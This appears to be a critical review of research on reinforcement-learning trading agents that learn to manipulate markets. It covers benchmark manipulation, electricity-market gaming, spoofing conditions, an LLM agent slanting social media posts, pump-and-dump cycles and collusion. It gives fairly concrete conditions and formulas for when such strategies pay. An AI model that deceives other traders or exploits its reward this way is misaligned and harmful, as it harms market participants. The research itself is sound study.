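It would have been more surprising if the agent had not learned to manipulate the benchmark. The researchers gave it 40 contracts on the benchmark, included their value in its reward and placed it in a market where its trades set the benchmark. Nothing in the market penalised it for moving prices. Manipulation was therefore the highest-scoring way to trade, and reinforcement learning is a method for finding high-scoring behaviour. The researchers seem to have expected this, since the abstract calls the trader a "benchmark manipulator" and lists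 the learned strategies among the "manipulative trading strategies" under study.

Both descriptions fit the facts, and the obvious control experiments would not distinguish between them. Supporters of either would expect an agent trained with no contracts to trade normally and one with ψ = −40 to push the benchmark down. They disagree about whether putting the contracts in the reward amounts to designing the manipulation.

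The University of Michigan's *Senate testimony* (2023), an account of Wellman's appearance, says that the research raises the issue of a potential mismatch between a developer's specification and an AI's actions. This goes further than the experiment supports. The agent's reward was total surplus, and the agent increased total surplus, so its actions matched the specification it received. There was a mismatch only if the developer also had in mind a rule that was left out of the reward, such as "make money without distorting the benchmark".

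However, it is easy to leave out, and this is the best argument for taking the authors' reading seriously. Suppose an oil refiner has agreed to buy crude at next month's benchmark price and also runs a trading program in the market that sets the benchmark. The refiner has an ordinary commercial reason to judge the program by the company's overall profit, because a program that ignored the purchase contract might take on risks the company already has. But the refiner pays less for its crude if the benchmark falls, so the contract is an outside position with a negative ψ. A program trained on overall profit would therefore have a reason to sell too cheaply while the benchmark was being set, even if nobody at the company had thought about manipulation.

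If the refiner rewarded the program only for its own trades, the program would no longer have that reason, though it could still be described as "seeking profit". In the benchmark experiment, the agent's profit included a position elsewhere, so the result is not evidence that an agent rewarded only for trading profit would try to move a benchmark. Such an agent could still find other kinds of manipulation. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) cites earlier work in which a learning agent "inadvertently" discovered spoofing while maximising its profit in a market where other traders paid attention to the order book.

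## Have agents learned to spoof, or to use one market to profit in another?

No published experiment appears to show an agent learning to spoof in one market to profit from a position in another. For this strategy to work, the price change in the first market must affect the price in the second. The nearest results come from simulated electricity markets, where agents learned to accept losses in one auction and earn more in the next. Other researchers have studied parts of the problem, including when spoofing is the most profitable way to trade and whether a trading agent will slant social media posts to suit its position.

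### What carries a price from one market to another

Suppose an agent trades in market A and holds a position in market B. Its reward has the same form as the benchmark trader's:

reward = trading profit in A + ψ × (change in B's price)

Here ψ is the number of units the agent holds in B. If ψ is 1,000 and the agent loses 300 by pushing A's price up one point, it comes out ahead when B's price rises by more than 0.3. How much B's price rises depends on the link between the markets.

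The most direct link between markets is cash settlement, as with the benchmark contracts. A one-point rise in the settlement price adds one point to the contract's value by definition, even if nobody trading B reacts.

An index also has a fixed formula. The Dow Jones Industrial Average adds up the share prices of 30 large companies and divides by a constant, so a one-dollar rise in any of those prices raises the index by the same amount. Someone who held options on the index and wanted to move it would therefore look for the share that costs least to move by a dollar.

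Arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, links markets more loosely. It keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares the fund owns, but only if other traders notice a gap and have the money to trade on it.

Spoofing makes each of these links harder to use, because a false order never trades and so cannot move a settlement average directly. Other traders in A have to respond to it first, and so do traders in B if the link is arbitrage. An agent that explores at random would get a reward only if those traders all responded as needed while it held the right position in B.

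### Agents that learned to game electricity markets

In much of Europe, a day-ahead auction matches electricity supply and demand across a wide zone without checking whether the lines inside the zone can carry the power. If they can't, the grid operator pays some plants to produce less and others to produce more, which is called redispatch. Van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* that a firm that expects redispatch can change its schedule in a way that adds to the congestion, and then get paid to relieve it.

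Suppose a power plant sits behind an overloaded line. Its electricity costs 50 euros per megawatt-hour to produce, and the day-ahead price is 40, so the plant would stay off if its owner bid the true cost. Instead, the owner offers power at 30 and sells 100 megawatt-hours at the market price of 40. The sale worsens the overload, so the grid operator needs the plant to stay off, and the owner agrees to buy back the commitment for 20 euros per megawatt-hour.

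| Plant's behaviour | Day-ahead market | Redispatch | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offers at cost, sells nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers below cost, line overloaded | −1,000 | +3,000 | +2,000 |
| Offers below cost, line not overloaded | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

(The redispatch gain is the 5,000 the plant saves by not producing, minus the 2,000 it pays back.)

In *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to bid in markets like these. They used TD3, a refinement of DDPG that trains on the lower of two critics' estimates because a single critic tends to overestimate rewards. The agent's inputs were its available and committed capacity, clearing prices from the past three days, weather forecasts and a signal for which markets were open. It chose a price and a quantity for each hour.

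The researchers first compared the agent with an earlier model by Sarfati and Holmberg, which calculated equilibrium bids for a small network with a day-ahead market and redispatch. Given the same choices, the agent learned the same strategy and earned 99.8 per cent of the calculated profit. Most of that profit came from increase-decrease gaming. Training took about 1,000 passes through one simulated day.

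This is good evidence that a learner can find a strategy that spans two markets, because there was a known answer to compare it with. But the agent didn't have to work out for itself that a loss in one market would lead to a profit in a later one. After each simulated day, the researchers credited every bid with the profit from its own market plus the slightly discounted profits from later ones. In the example above, the losing day-ahead sale would get a reward of −1,000 + 0.99 × 3,000 = 1,970. The benchmark trader got similar help from its running credit.

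Zobernig and colleagues then added two markets for the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance, along with Austrian load and price data. With the same total training, an agent that trained on all four markets from the start earned much less than one that learned the reserve markets first, then redispatch, and then all of them together. The researchers report that the first agent settled on a compromise between the markets and failed to exploit the connections between them. Adding markets therefore made the strategy harder to find, at least with this method. Profits also fell slightly when the researchers let the grid operator use reserve power for redispatch as well, which made it harder for the agent to trace the effects of its bids.

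*Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Montazeri and colleagues, 2025) simulates aggregators, which are firms that trade electricity for groups of households. Each aggregator has one learning program that bids in a day-ahead market and another that later sells changes to the schedule. The first program is rewarded either for profit in its own market or for the aggregator's profit across all the markets. When every aggregator used the second reward, they paid more in the day-ahead market but saved more afterwards, and total profit rose by 40.6 per cent on average. The programs also shared information in that case, so the change in reward may not explain the whole gain.

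Zhang and colleagues call this arbitrage. Van der Holst and colleagues cite the same paper as a case of learned increase-decrease gaming, and point out that the agents did not know other participants' costs or details of the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Market-Oriented Grid User Behavior* (Tran and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which agents also learned gaming strategies across a zonal market and a local one, and those strategies increased congestion.

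Unlike the trader in the formula, who starts with a position in the second market, the electricity agents create theirs by selling in the first. They are also not spoofing, because the auction holds them to any offer it accepts.

None of these experiments deals with transmission rights, which pay the difference in electricity prices between two places. A firm that owned such rights would have a reason to bid at a loss to widen the difference. Crypto and prediction markets offer similar opportunities. The price of a perpetual future, a crypto contract with no end date, follows the ordinary, or spot, price of a coin. The contract's owner could therefore gain by pushing up the spot price, as could someone who had bet on the coin finishing the day above a certain price. Whether learning agents would find these strategies remains an open question.

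### Options and funds

An agent that trades both options and shares can also have a motive to manipulate. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a given date. The option's seller loses money if the share rises far enough above that price, and so would benefit from pushing the share down.

*Deep Hedging with Market Impact* (2024) studies an agent in this position. The agent has sold a call option and must hedge by building up a holding of the share to offset losses on the option, but its trades move the share's price. In *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025), an agent learned to limit its effect on the price rather than profit from it. The agent starts having sold 100 options and would need about 75 units of the underlying asset for a complete hedge. In the run that the paper illustrates, it buys only about 50 at first because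 buying more would push the price too far against it. It also adjusts its option quotes to attract sellers and reduce its position.

Researchers have simulated the link between a fund and its underlying shares, but not an agent that learns to exploit it. *Towards Explaining Exchange Traded Funds' Impact on Market Volatility* (Shearer, Byrd and Balch, 2019) simulated a market with two shares and an exchange-traded fund, which trades like a share but represents a basket of other shares. Here the basket contained one of each share. Each of the three had 100 background traders. Another 50 traders bought or sold the fund whenever its price drifted from the basket's value, and 50 more traded the fund against the shares. At one o'clock, a scripted trader rapidly sold a large amount of the first share, which briefly crashed its price.

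When the first share crashed, the second briefly rose because of the trading rules, although the researchers had expected the crash to spread. Suppose each share trades at 1,000 dollars and the fund at 2,000. If the first share drops to 980, the basket is worth 1,980, which is 20 dollars less than the fund. Arbitrageurs then sell the fund and buy the basket, including the second share, which pushes that share above 1,000.

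A manipulator who owned the second share would therefore have to push the first share's price down, while one who owned the fund would push it up. A learning agent could find the right direction by trial and error, but all the traders in this simulation followed fixed rules. The researchers left learning to future work.

### When is spoofing the best strategy?

Spoofing within a single market has received more attention. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, asked what must be true of an order book for spoofing to be an algorithm's best strategy.

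Their answer depends on order-book imbalance. If V_b is the number of shares that traders are bidding for at the best bid and V_a is the number on offer at the best ask, the imbalance is:

imbalance = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

The imbalance lies between −1 and 1. Cartea and colleagues call the book buy-heavy if the imbalance is above 1/3, sell-heavy if it is below −1/3, and neutral in between. So a buy-heavy book has more than twice as many shares at the best bid as at the best ask.

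They measured how trading in six companies' shares on Nasdaq varied with imbalance in April 2023. These figures are for Apple. A market order is an order to trade immediately at the best available price.

| Apple | Sell-heavy | Neutral | Buy-heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy market orders per second | 0.060 | 0.176 | 0.525 |
| Average size of those orders, in shares | 146 | 111 | 62 |
| Shares bought per second | 8.7 | 19.6 | 32.7 |
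| Chance that an offer to sell at the best ask trades within 5 seconds | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Chance that a bid at the best bid trades within 5 seconds | 62% | 52% | 47% |

(The third row multiplies the first two, before rounding.)

Buy market orders arrive almost nine times as often when the order book is buy-heavy as when it is sell-heavy. The orders are smaller in a buy-heavy book, but traders still buy nearly four times as many shares per second. They treat heavy demand as a sign that the price will rise and hurry to buy, so anyone offering shares sells them sooner.

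An order doesn't have to be very large to tilt the book. Apple's book averaged 583 shares at the best bid and 600 at the best ask, so an extra bid for about 620 shares would be enough to make it buy-heavy.

### Spoofing as a sequence of ordinary orders

The model's trader is a market maker, who earns money by buying at the best bid and selling at the best ask. At each step, the inputs to the market maker's algorithm are its current inventory and which of the three regimes the book is in. The algorithm can place a small or large limit order on either side, buy or sell one unit immediately, or do nothing. Unfilled limit orders expire before the next step.

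None of these actions is labelled as spoofing. In the model, the algorithm counts as spoofing when it places a large buy order at one step and a sell order at the next, or the reverse. The large buy order makes the book buy-heavy, which benefits the sell order.

The reward at each step is the change in the market maker's wealth minus a penalty for inventory:

reward = change in wealth − α × (inventory)²

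The constant α measures inventory aversion, or how heavily the market maker weighs the risk of holding stock. Suppose it has one unit of Apple to sell, and the book is sell-heavy. If it offers the unit now, it has a 44 per cent chance of selling within five seconds. If it first posts a large buy order, its offer at the next step has a 58 per cent chance. But the large order may trade. The model gives it the same 62 per cent chance as an ordinary bid in a sell-heavy book, though only one unit can trade. The market maker would then own two units, and its penalty per step would rise from α to 4α.

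A market maker with a high α will not take that risk. As α rises, the best action for a market maker with too much stock changes from a buy order to a sell order, then to an immediate sale at a worse price. Spoofing is best in the range of α where a large buy order makes sense now and a sell order makes sense once the book has tilted. A market maker that tolerates more inventory risk therefore spoofs more often.

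The other factor is the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best ask. A limit order that trades earns half the spread, while a market order costs half. If the spread is almost zero, the market maker can get rid of unwanted stock immediately at almost no cost, so it has no reason to wait or to mislead anyone. A wider spread makes spoofing worthwhile for a larger range of α.

Spoofers usually want their large orders to go unfilled, but this market maker sometimes wants them to trade. If its large buy order trades, it has bought a unit at the bid and can sell it at the ask sooner than usual because the book has tilted. In an Amazon example with two units in stock, spoofing was the best strategy only when the market maker wanted the large order to trade. In the same example for Cisco, spoofing was sometimes best because the market maker wanted that trade and sometimes because it wanted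 to reduce inventory. A definition based on an intention to cancel would therefore miss some of the model's "spoofing".

### What the Nasdaq test can establish

Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing is the best strategy for some range of α if offers to sell trade more often than bids in a buy-heavy book, and bids trade more often than offers in a sell-heavy one. The proof also requires the chance that each kind of order trades to rise or fall steadily across the three regimes. Apple met the two main conditions at five seconds. In a buy-heavy book, offers traded 58 per cent of the time and bids 47 per cent, while in a sell-heavy book, bids traded 62 per cent of the time and offers 44 per cent. All six shares met these two conditions at every interval tested (half a second, one second and five seconds).

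The paper concludes that algorithms "will learn" to spoof for some values of α, but it assumes that the algorithm finds the best strategy. The researchers calculated that strategy from known probabilities. When they used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action, they started it from the calculated solution. The paper therefore shows that spoofing is the market maker's best strategy for those values of α, but not that an agent would learn it from scratch.

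The result also depends on how traders respond to a false order. The Nasdaq figures mostly describe what happens when the book tilts in normal trading. Some of those tilts may reflect real news, so traders might have bought even without the tilt. The model assumes that traders respond the same way to an order the market maker places only to influence them, however often it does this. In the Amazon simulation with five-second steps, a lone market maker that started with no inventory spoofed about 25 times in 50 steps.

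The main version also assumes that a large order tilts the book every time. The researchers relaxed this assumption and found that their conditions still held for most of the shares if a large order tilted the book between 50 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the share. For Cisco and Intel, it had to do so at least 80 per cent of the time, and in some cases 96 per cent.

They also tried two market makers at once in a Cisco simulation with half-second steps. Both started with four units too many and continued learning together. One ended up not spoofing at all, while the other spoofed about 15 times in 50 steps. The first could exploit the tilted book without posting false orders itself. Goldstein (2026) likewise reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that learning algorithms in simulated markets find ways to collude and even to manipulate prices.

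This model could not easily produce cross-market spoofing, because a false order changes how soon other orders trade but not the asset's price. A position in a linked market would therefore gain nothing. To study cross-market spoofing, a researcher would first have to add the effect of imbalance on prices. Cartea and colleagues note that, in practice, a false order and the trade it helps can be in different order books, which makes spoofing harder to detect.

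### How much of the strategy did the researchers supply?

In the 2015 model by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, the agent could choose a spoof as a single action, so it did not have to put the steps together itself. It managed a portfolio of two futures contracts in a rising market and moved between levels of growth on a small grid, trying to reach a target. It could buy or sell either contract honestly, make a "manipulative" purchase or sale, or do nothing. A manipulative purchase stood for the whole sequence: post a large false sell order, cancel it and buy at the better price.

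One square on the model's grid was blocked to represent a lack of willing traders, and the agent could move the obstacle by manipulating the market. The researchers wanted to know when manipulation would beat honest trading and how regulators could make it less attractive. The model can help with those questions, but spoofing was already one of the agent's options, so the agent only had to choose whether to use it. The agent held two contracts, but it spoofed each one to get a better price on that same contract, so this was not cross-market manipulation.

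Researchers can also build the behaviour into the reward. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* models retail trading habits and manipulation by giving agents extra reward for following price trends and for trading a lot. Heavy trading by such an agent therefore follows directly from its reward.

Cartea and colleagues supplied less than either of these, since their algorithm had to combine two steps and was not explicitly rewarded for spoofing. But they did give it a large order that expires after one step and reliably misleads everyone else, which is most of what a spoofer needs.

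### A trader that writes social media posts

Byrd's *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* gave a trading agent a way to influence other traders outside the order book. The simulated exchange replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies' shares and one fund on five days. About every 30 seconds, the agent looked at its holdings, its open orders and recent snapshots of the order book. It used TD3, like the electricity agent, to choose how many shares to buy or sell and a sentiment between −1 and 1.

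A program translated the sentiment into words such as "extremely negative" and passed them to a small language model, along with a list of recent orders. The model wrote a post in the style of an opinionated stock analyst. The trading agent never saw the post and had no information about what its second number did. Its reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio.

The posts went into a simulated feed with many others that language models had written earlier. Only one trader read the feed, and it acted about once a minute. It took a random sample of new posts and used another language model to label each as positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence score. It then added up the scores for each label and traded on the assumption that the price would follow the sentiment with the highest total. The trader used a fixed rule, so it could not learn to give less weight to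 posts from an unreliable source.

Byrd compared three arrangements. The table gives the agent's average profit in dollars for one hour of trading, for all nine securities and for five of them.

| Security | Agent without the reader | With the reader, no posts | With the reader and posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all nine | 518 | 533 | 803 |
| Apple | 385 | 570 | 893 |
| AMD | 837 | 437 | 1,200 |
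| Tesla | 164 | 826 | 1,344 |
| Alphabet | 506 | 742 | 299 |
| Palantir | 137 | 33 | −15 |

When the agent posted, its average profit rose by about 50 per cent, with gains in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to influence the reader's trades to its own advantage.

The experiment demonstrates that such an agent can be built, but the results are noisy. The average profit on Tesla rose more when the reader joined the market than when the agent began posting. For AMD, it fell by 400 dollars when the reader joined. If the 180 trials in each of the last two arrangements were independent, chance would produce a difference as large as the overall gain of 270 dollars about one time in six. Both arrangements used the same five days, so a day-by-day comparison might give a clearer answer. Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of data that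 the agent had trained on. When the agent traded without the reader on a later half-hour, its average profit was only 20 dollars.

The reader's losses do not account for the gain either, because its average loss rose only from about 17 dollars to 20, or 14 per cent. Most of the agent's extra profit must have come from trades against the replayed orders, whose owners could not react to the posts or to the changed prices. A more direct test would be to check whether the agent posted optimistically when it owned shares and pessimistically when it was betting on a fall.

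Learning to slant posts is also easier than learning to manipulate across markets. Posting costs nothing, so it does not lower the first term of the linked reward, and the agent never has to accept a loss. It only has to learn which sentiment goes with which position. Byrd suggests replacing the fixed reader with one that learns, to find out how much manipulation it takes before the reader starts to ignore the feed.

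## How readily do agents find these strategies?

One successful experiment shows that an agent can find a manipulative strategy, but not how much training the agent needs or how often it fails. Tsaknaki and colleagues studied the amount of training most directly, asking how much data a DDPG agent needs to find a profitable round trip, a series of trades that starts and ends with a holding of zero. The agent trades in a single market and has no outside position, so it can profit only by moving the price and then trading at the new level.

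### Why a round trip can make money

Each trade in their model has two effects on the price. Temporary impact worsens the price of that trade alone. Buying v units costs 0.0003 × v more per unit than the current price, and selling v units brings in that much less. Permanent impact shifts the price for every later trade, up after a purchase and down after a sale, by:

0.0001 × v^0.1

The exponent of 0.1 makes permanent impact concave, so a trade's effect on the price grows much more slowly than its size. One purchase of 20 units moves the price only 1.35 times as far as a purchase of one unit, but 20 purchases of one unit move it 20 times as far. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large trades that push it down much less. If the trader sells everything in a single final trade, the permanent impact of that sale doesn't reduce the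 proceeds, because it starts with the next trade.

Tsaknaki and colleagues first let the trader use only one buying speed and one selling speed. The trader buys α units at each of the first n steps, then sells the whole holding in equal parts over the remaining 21 − n. Its expected cash at the end is:

expected cash = A × α^1.1 − B × α²

A = 0.00005 × n × [(n + 1) − (20 − n) × (n / (21 − n))^0.1]

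B = 0.0003 × [n + n² / (21 − n)]

The first term is the gain from selling at a higher price, and the second is the cost of temporary impact. The best buying speed is (1.1 × A / 2B)^(1/0.9). Here are the results for 20 and 18 buying steps:

| | Buy 20 times, sell once | Buy 18 times, sell 3 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.0210 | 0.0149 |
| B | 0.1260 | 0.0378 |
| Units bought at each step | 0.070 | 0.184 |
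| Largest holding | 1.41 | 3.30 |
| Gain from the higher price | 0.0011 | 0.0023 |
| Cost of temporary impact | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
| Expected cash | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |

The best split is eighteen purchases and three sales. Temporary costs grow with the square of each trade's size, so selling in three parts lets the trader build up more than twice the holding that a single sale would allow.

With linear permanent impact (an exponent of 1), the gain from 20 purchases and one sale would be 0.021 × α² and the cost would be 0.126 × α², so the trader would lose money at any size. With an exponent of 0.1, the gain shrinks more slowly than the cost as α falls, so a small enough round trip is always profitable.

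The exponent of 0.1 makes this market unusually easy to exploit. Many researchers model the impact of large orders with a square root, which is an exponent of 0.5. With that exponent and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives a best expected cash of about 0.00006, roughly a nineteenth as much.

### What the agent achieved

The researchers trained the agent for 500 episodes, then tested it in 1,000 new runs. They compared it with a method that is given the form of the price equations but has to estimate the three constants. This method estimates them from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each split evenly over 21 steps, and then calculates the best strategy for those estimates.

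How readily agents find these strategies depends on how much the price moves at random. The researchers tested volatilities of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.0168, the last taken from Microsoft shares in April 2018. Random movement makes the price-impact exponent very hard to estimate. At a volatility of 0.0168, the average estimate from 500 orders was 0.99, which would mean almost linear impact, when the true exponent was 0.1.

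At the Microsoft volatility, no method made a statistically significant profit. The agent averaged 0.0011 per run, which could easily be chance. The rival lost an average of 0.41 with 5,000 orders and 0.59 with 500. Even the two-speed strategy with the true constants failed the test. That strategy is profitable on average, because the formula for expected cash does not include volatility, but random gains and losses were about 140 times larger than the profit. Detecting it would take about 74,000 runs instead of 1,000.

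At a volatility of 0.003, the agent averaged 0.0005, and this was significant. The rival averaged 0.0001 with 5,000 orders and lost 0.26 with 500, so the agent did better with a tenth of the data. The two strategies calculated from the true constants earned more on average, 0.0014 and 0.0025, but their results varied too much to pass the usual 5 per cent test. (The paper's text counts the first of them as significant, although its p-value is 0.07.)

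At 0.002, the rival with 5,000 orders did better than the agent, averaging 0.0013 against 0.0005. With only 500 orders it still lost money.

The comparison is uneven. The researchers repeated the rival's whole procedure 100 times and averaged the results, because they depended heavily on which orders it encountered. They report only one result for the agent at each volatility, so readers can't tell how much its figures would change if it were trained again.

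The researchers calculated the Microsoft figure, 0.0168, as the volatility over an entire large order, but the model applies it to each of the 21 steps. Spread over the order, it would be 0.0168 / √21, or about 0.0037 per step, which is close to their middle setting. They also scaled the impact constants to 0.0168, so this doesn't settle which setting is realistic. Still, the failure at the highest volatility may be less discouraging for a would-be manipulator than it seems.

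### How much of the strategy did the agent find?

The agent's final strategy was to buy at each of the first 20 steps and sell everything at the last one. Its reward for each step was:

reward = price × quantity − 0.0003 × quantity²

The quantity is positive for a purchase, so buying one unit at a price of 100 earns a reward of almost 100, although a real trader would have paid 100. The agent earns this kind of reward for buying at every step, whether or not the round trip makes money. At the last step, it has to sell whatever it holds.

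The researchers acknowledge that the reward determines whether the agent buys or sells first. When they reversed the sign of the reward's first term, which makes the reward resemble the trader's actual cash flow, the agent learned to sell for 20 steps instead. Selling first and buying back later is just as profitable in this model, since purchases and sales have equal and opposite effects. An agent that weighed the whole round trip would therefore have had no reason to prefer either direction, but this one chose whichever gave an immediate reward.

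So the steady buying came from the reward, and the large final sale came from the rules. That leaves the size of the purchases. By the formula above, buying at an even pace for 20 steps and selling once is profitable only below about 0.137 units per step, and the agent could buy up to 15. At one unit per step, it would lose 0.105 per round trip and need about 200 profitable round trips to recover each loss.

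The agent ended up in the profitable range. The spread of its test results fits purchases of about 0.05 units per step, or one unit in total, and the formula gives an expected cash of 0.00045 for that strategy, close to the 0.0005 it earned. The printed reward cannot explain such small purchases, so something else must have limited them. The quantity that maximises the reward at any one step is the price divided by 0.0006, which is 1,667 units even at a price of 1, so the agent should have bought the maximum of 15 every time. Instead, its trades became smaller during training.

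The spread of the agent's results also rose in proportion to volatility, which suggests that it traded about the same amount at all three volatilities. Learning the right trade size from profits and losses should have been much harder when the market was noisier. A simpler explanation is that the set-up led to small, steady purchases regardless of profit. In a market with such concave impact, any agent that buys a little at each step and has to sell at the end will make money on average.

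The paper therefore gives good evidence that this training method can find a profitable manipulation with little data, but rather weak evidence that the agent discovered why it works. A better test would reward the agent with its actual cash flow, let it choose when to sell, and penalize it for any holdings left unsold. If it still bought slowly and sold quickly, it would have found the strategy itself.

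### Learning to pump a price

In other studies, the profit depends on how other traders behave. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta's genetic algorithm traded against trend-followers, who buy because the price has risen. It learned to buy until they joined in, then sell to them at the higher price. The search took about 15 million market simulations. Mizuta ran the whole experiment once and left for future work the question of how easily an algorithm finds manipulation.

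*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) also evolved a strategy instead of training it step by step. The trader was a small neural network that decided each day how much to buy and sell in a market with 20,000 retail traders, most of whom followed recent price movements. An evolutionary method generated 40 versions of the network at a time, scored each on its total return over 2,000 trading days, and used the best to generate the next 40. Over 800 rounds, it scored 32,000 versions.

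The resulting trader went through about nine cycles in 2,000 days. In a typical cycle it bought for 26 days, then bought and sold at the same time for 38 days to push the price further up, then sold for 130 days and mostly waited for 28. It earned 37.7 per cent on average. Fixed rules did much worse. One that bought after rises and sold after falls lost 3.9 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues' model includes wash trading, in which a trader trades with itself to create a false impression of activity. In the model, simultaneous purchases and sales raise the price without changing the trader's holding. But the trader didn't depend on this. When the researchers removed the effect of wash trading on the price without retraining the network, its average return rose slightly, from 36.7 to 39.7 per cent.

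The researchers had at one point added a bonus for completing cycles to the reward, which would seriously weaken the result if the cycles depended on it. When they retrained the network on total return alone, it still produced between 6 and 11 cycles and made a larger profit. Few of the other studies include this useful check.

The word "necessary" in the title is harder to support. It comes from simplified equations in which a fixed rule replaces the trained trader. With linear impact, those equations no longer produce a lasting cycle. But trained traders made money even when they had too little capital for the equations to predict one. Linear impact could therefore rule out lasting cycles and still allow a profitable pump-and-dump. Training a new network in a market with linear impact would test this directly.

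### When several agents have to cooperate

Manipulation is harder for a trader that shares a market with other manipulators, because they all have to push the price at the same time. Goldstein describes experiments he ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji to test whether learning agents can do this without communicating. The agents use Q-learning, like Cartea and colleagues' market maker. Basic "reactive" agents only update their estimates of each action's value from past outcomes. Others also have a planning component that helps them anticipate how the market will develop.

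When the asset's underlying value rose, the planning agents bought heavily and pushed the price above it. Momentum traders, who follow recent price movements, then bought too. The planning agents sold as the price returned to the underlying value. Reactive agents did not produce this pattern.

The abstract of *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a paper presented by Dou (2026), explains why the strategy is difficult to sustain. Once the price is far above the underlying value, each agent would rather sell before the others do. And if an agent abandons the strategy before a large bubble has formed, the others can do little to punish it. The planning agents overcame both problems, but settled on destabilising strategies only when trend-following was strong.

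This suggests that the learning method matters as well as the market. A pump-and-dump loses money at first, and an agent that learns only from recent outcomes may abandon it before the profit arrives. Planning is one way to avoid this. The evolutionary experiments instead scored only complete runs, so the order of losses and gains within a run made no difference, but this required many simulations. The benchmark experiment needed neither planning nor whole-run scoring, because its agent was rewarded for each push as soon as it moved the average.

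### How well do learners account for their own price impact?

Any manipulator has to learn how its own trades change the price. Gufler and colleagues measured this skill in a setting with no opportunity to manipulate, by comparing DDPG traders with the best possible policy. Each trader repeatedly divided its wealth between one stock and a risk-free asset, and its reward was the return over one period. The researchers based the market on data for ten large American companies.

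A trader with more money moves the price more, so it should put a smaller share of its wealth into the stock. When a lone trader's wealth rose from 1 to 10 per cent of the stock's total market value, the best policy was to cut that share by 37 percentage points. The learners cut it by 28 percentage points on average, so they had learned to adjust for their size, but only by about three-quarters of the best amount.

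This reduced profits. A small lone learner earned 3.7 per cent per period, compared with 4.6 per cent for the best policy. At the larger size it earned almost nothing, while the best policy earned 2.2 per cent. Five learners who together had the same amount of money lost about 1.8 per cent per period, whereas fully informed traders in their place would have gained 1.2 per cent.

During training, each learner tried random trades, which moved the price and made it harder for the others to learn the effect of their own trades. In the five-trader case, a learner trained alongside four traders already following the best strategy earned 2.8 per cent more per period than one trained alongside four other learners, when both were tested against the same opponents.

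An agent that underestimates its own impact might undervalue moving a benchmark, or it might move the benchmark too far because it underestimates the cost. The experiment cannot show which of these happens. But it does suggest that most of the manipulation studies, which use a single learner, may overstate how well agents would do in a market where many are learning at once.

### What the designers supplied

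These experiments gave their agents very different amounts of help:

| Study | What the agent was rewarded for | What made the market exploitable | When feedback came |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark experiment | Trading profit plus the value of its contracts | Its own trades helped set the benchmark | At each step |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | Buying, minus a cost for large trades | Concave price impact | At each step |
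| Mizuta | Profit | Trend-followers | After a complete run |
| Zhou and colleagues | Total return | Square-root impact and trend-followers | After a complete run |
| Goldstein | Trading profit | Momentum traders | At each step |
| *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* | Return plus a bonus for trading a lot | Nothing, since its trades did not move prices | At each step |

Only the benchmark experiment included an outside position in the reward. The others show that agents can learn to profit from moving the price in a single market, which is a related but different strategy. An agent with no outside position has to reverse its trades without losing what it gained, which is possible only if impact is concave or other traders follow the agent. An agent with a large enough position in a benchmark doesn't have to reverse its trades. If the reward leaves out that position, the agent can't gain from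 benchmark manipulation, but if the reward includes it, this strategy may well be easier to find than a pump-and-dump.

An agent's available actions also limit which strategies it can find. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on supervising AI in finance, describes an earlier experiment in which a trader rewarded only for profit could discover spoofing, so long as it could place and cancel limit orders. An agent that can only trade immediately at the market price cannot spoof, whatever its reward. Under Cartea and colleagues' conditions for spoofing, the false order must also shift the balance of the order book enough to change how soon other orders trade. Byrd's 2025 agent likewise needed control of a sentiment setting and a reader that could not learn to distrust its posts.

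*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (October 2026) uses a bonus for frequent trading to represent wash trading and front-running (trading ahead of someone else's order). The "manipulator" that receives the bonus can only buy, sell or hold, in steps of half its maximum position, and it learns from recorded cryptocurrency prices that do not respond to its trades, so it cannot manipulate anything. The experiment can show how a trader that prefers frequent trading behaves, which is its stated purpose, but it does not test whether a profit-seeking agent would develop that preference.

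### From "can be found" to "is usually found"

To show that agents usually find a manipulative strategy, researchers would have to train many agents from different random starting points and report how many ended up manipulating.

Few of them have done this. Tsaknaki and colleagues show four training runs, and the average across them moves clearly towards buying. Even if all four succeeded, the true success rate would be very uncertain. An agent that found the strategy in only 47 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all four. To have the same chance of succeeding in twenty runs out of twenty, it would need to find the strategy in 86 per cent of runs.

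Zhou and colleagues tested one trained network in 20 simulated markets and reported a profit in all of them. This shows that the finished strategy is reliable, but not that training reliably produces it. The paper's supplementary experiments are better evidence on that question. The researchers trained new networks for five strengths of trend-following and four amounts of capital, and tried a simpler type of network. All of these made money. They trained two of the networks for longer to make sure that the search had settled, so the strategy may have been slower to find in some markets than in others.

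Goldstein does not report the number of runs or the share in which the agents coordinated. Mizuta's single run is not enough to estimate how often agents find these strategies, regardless of how many simulations it contained.

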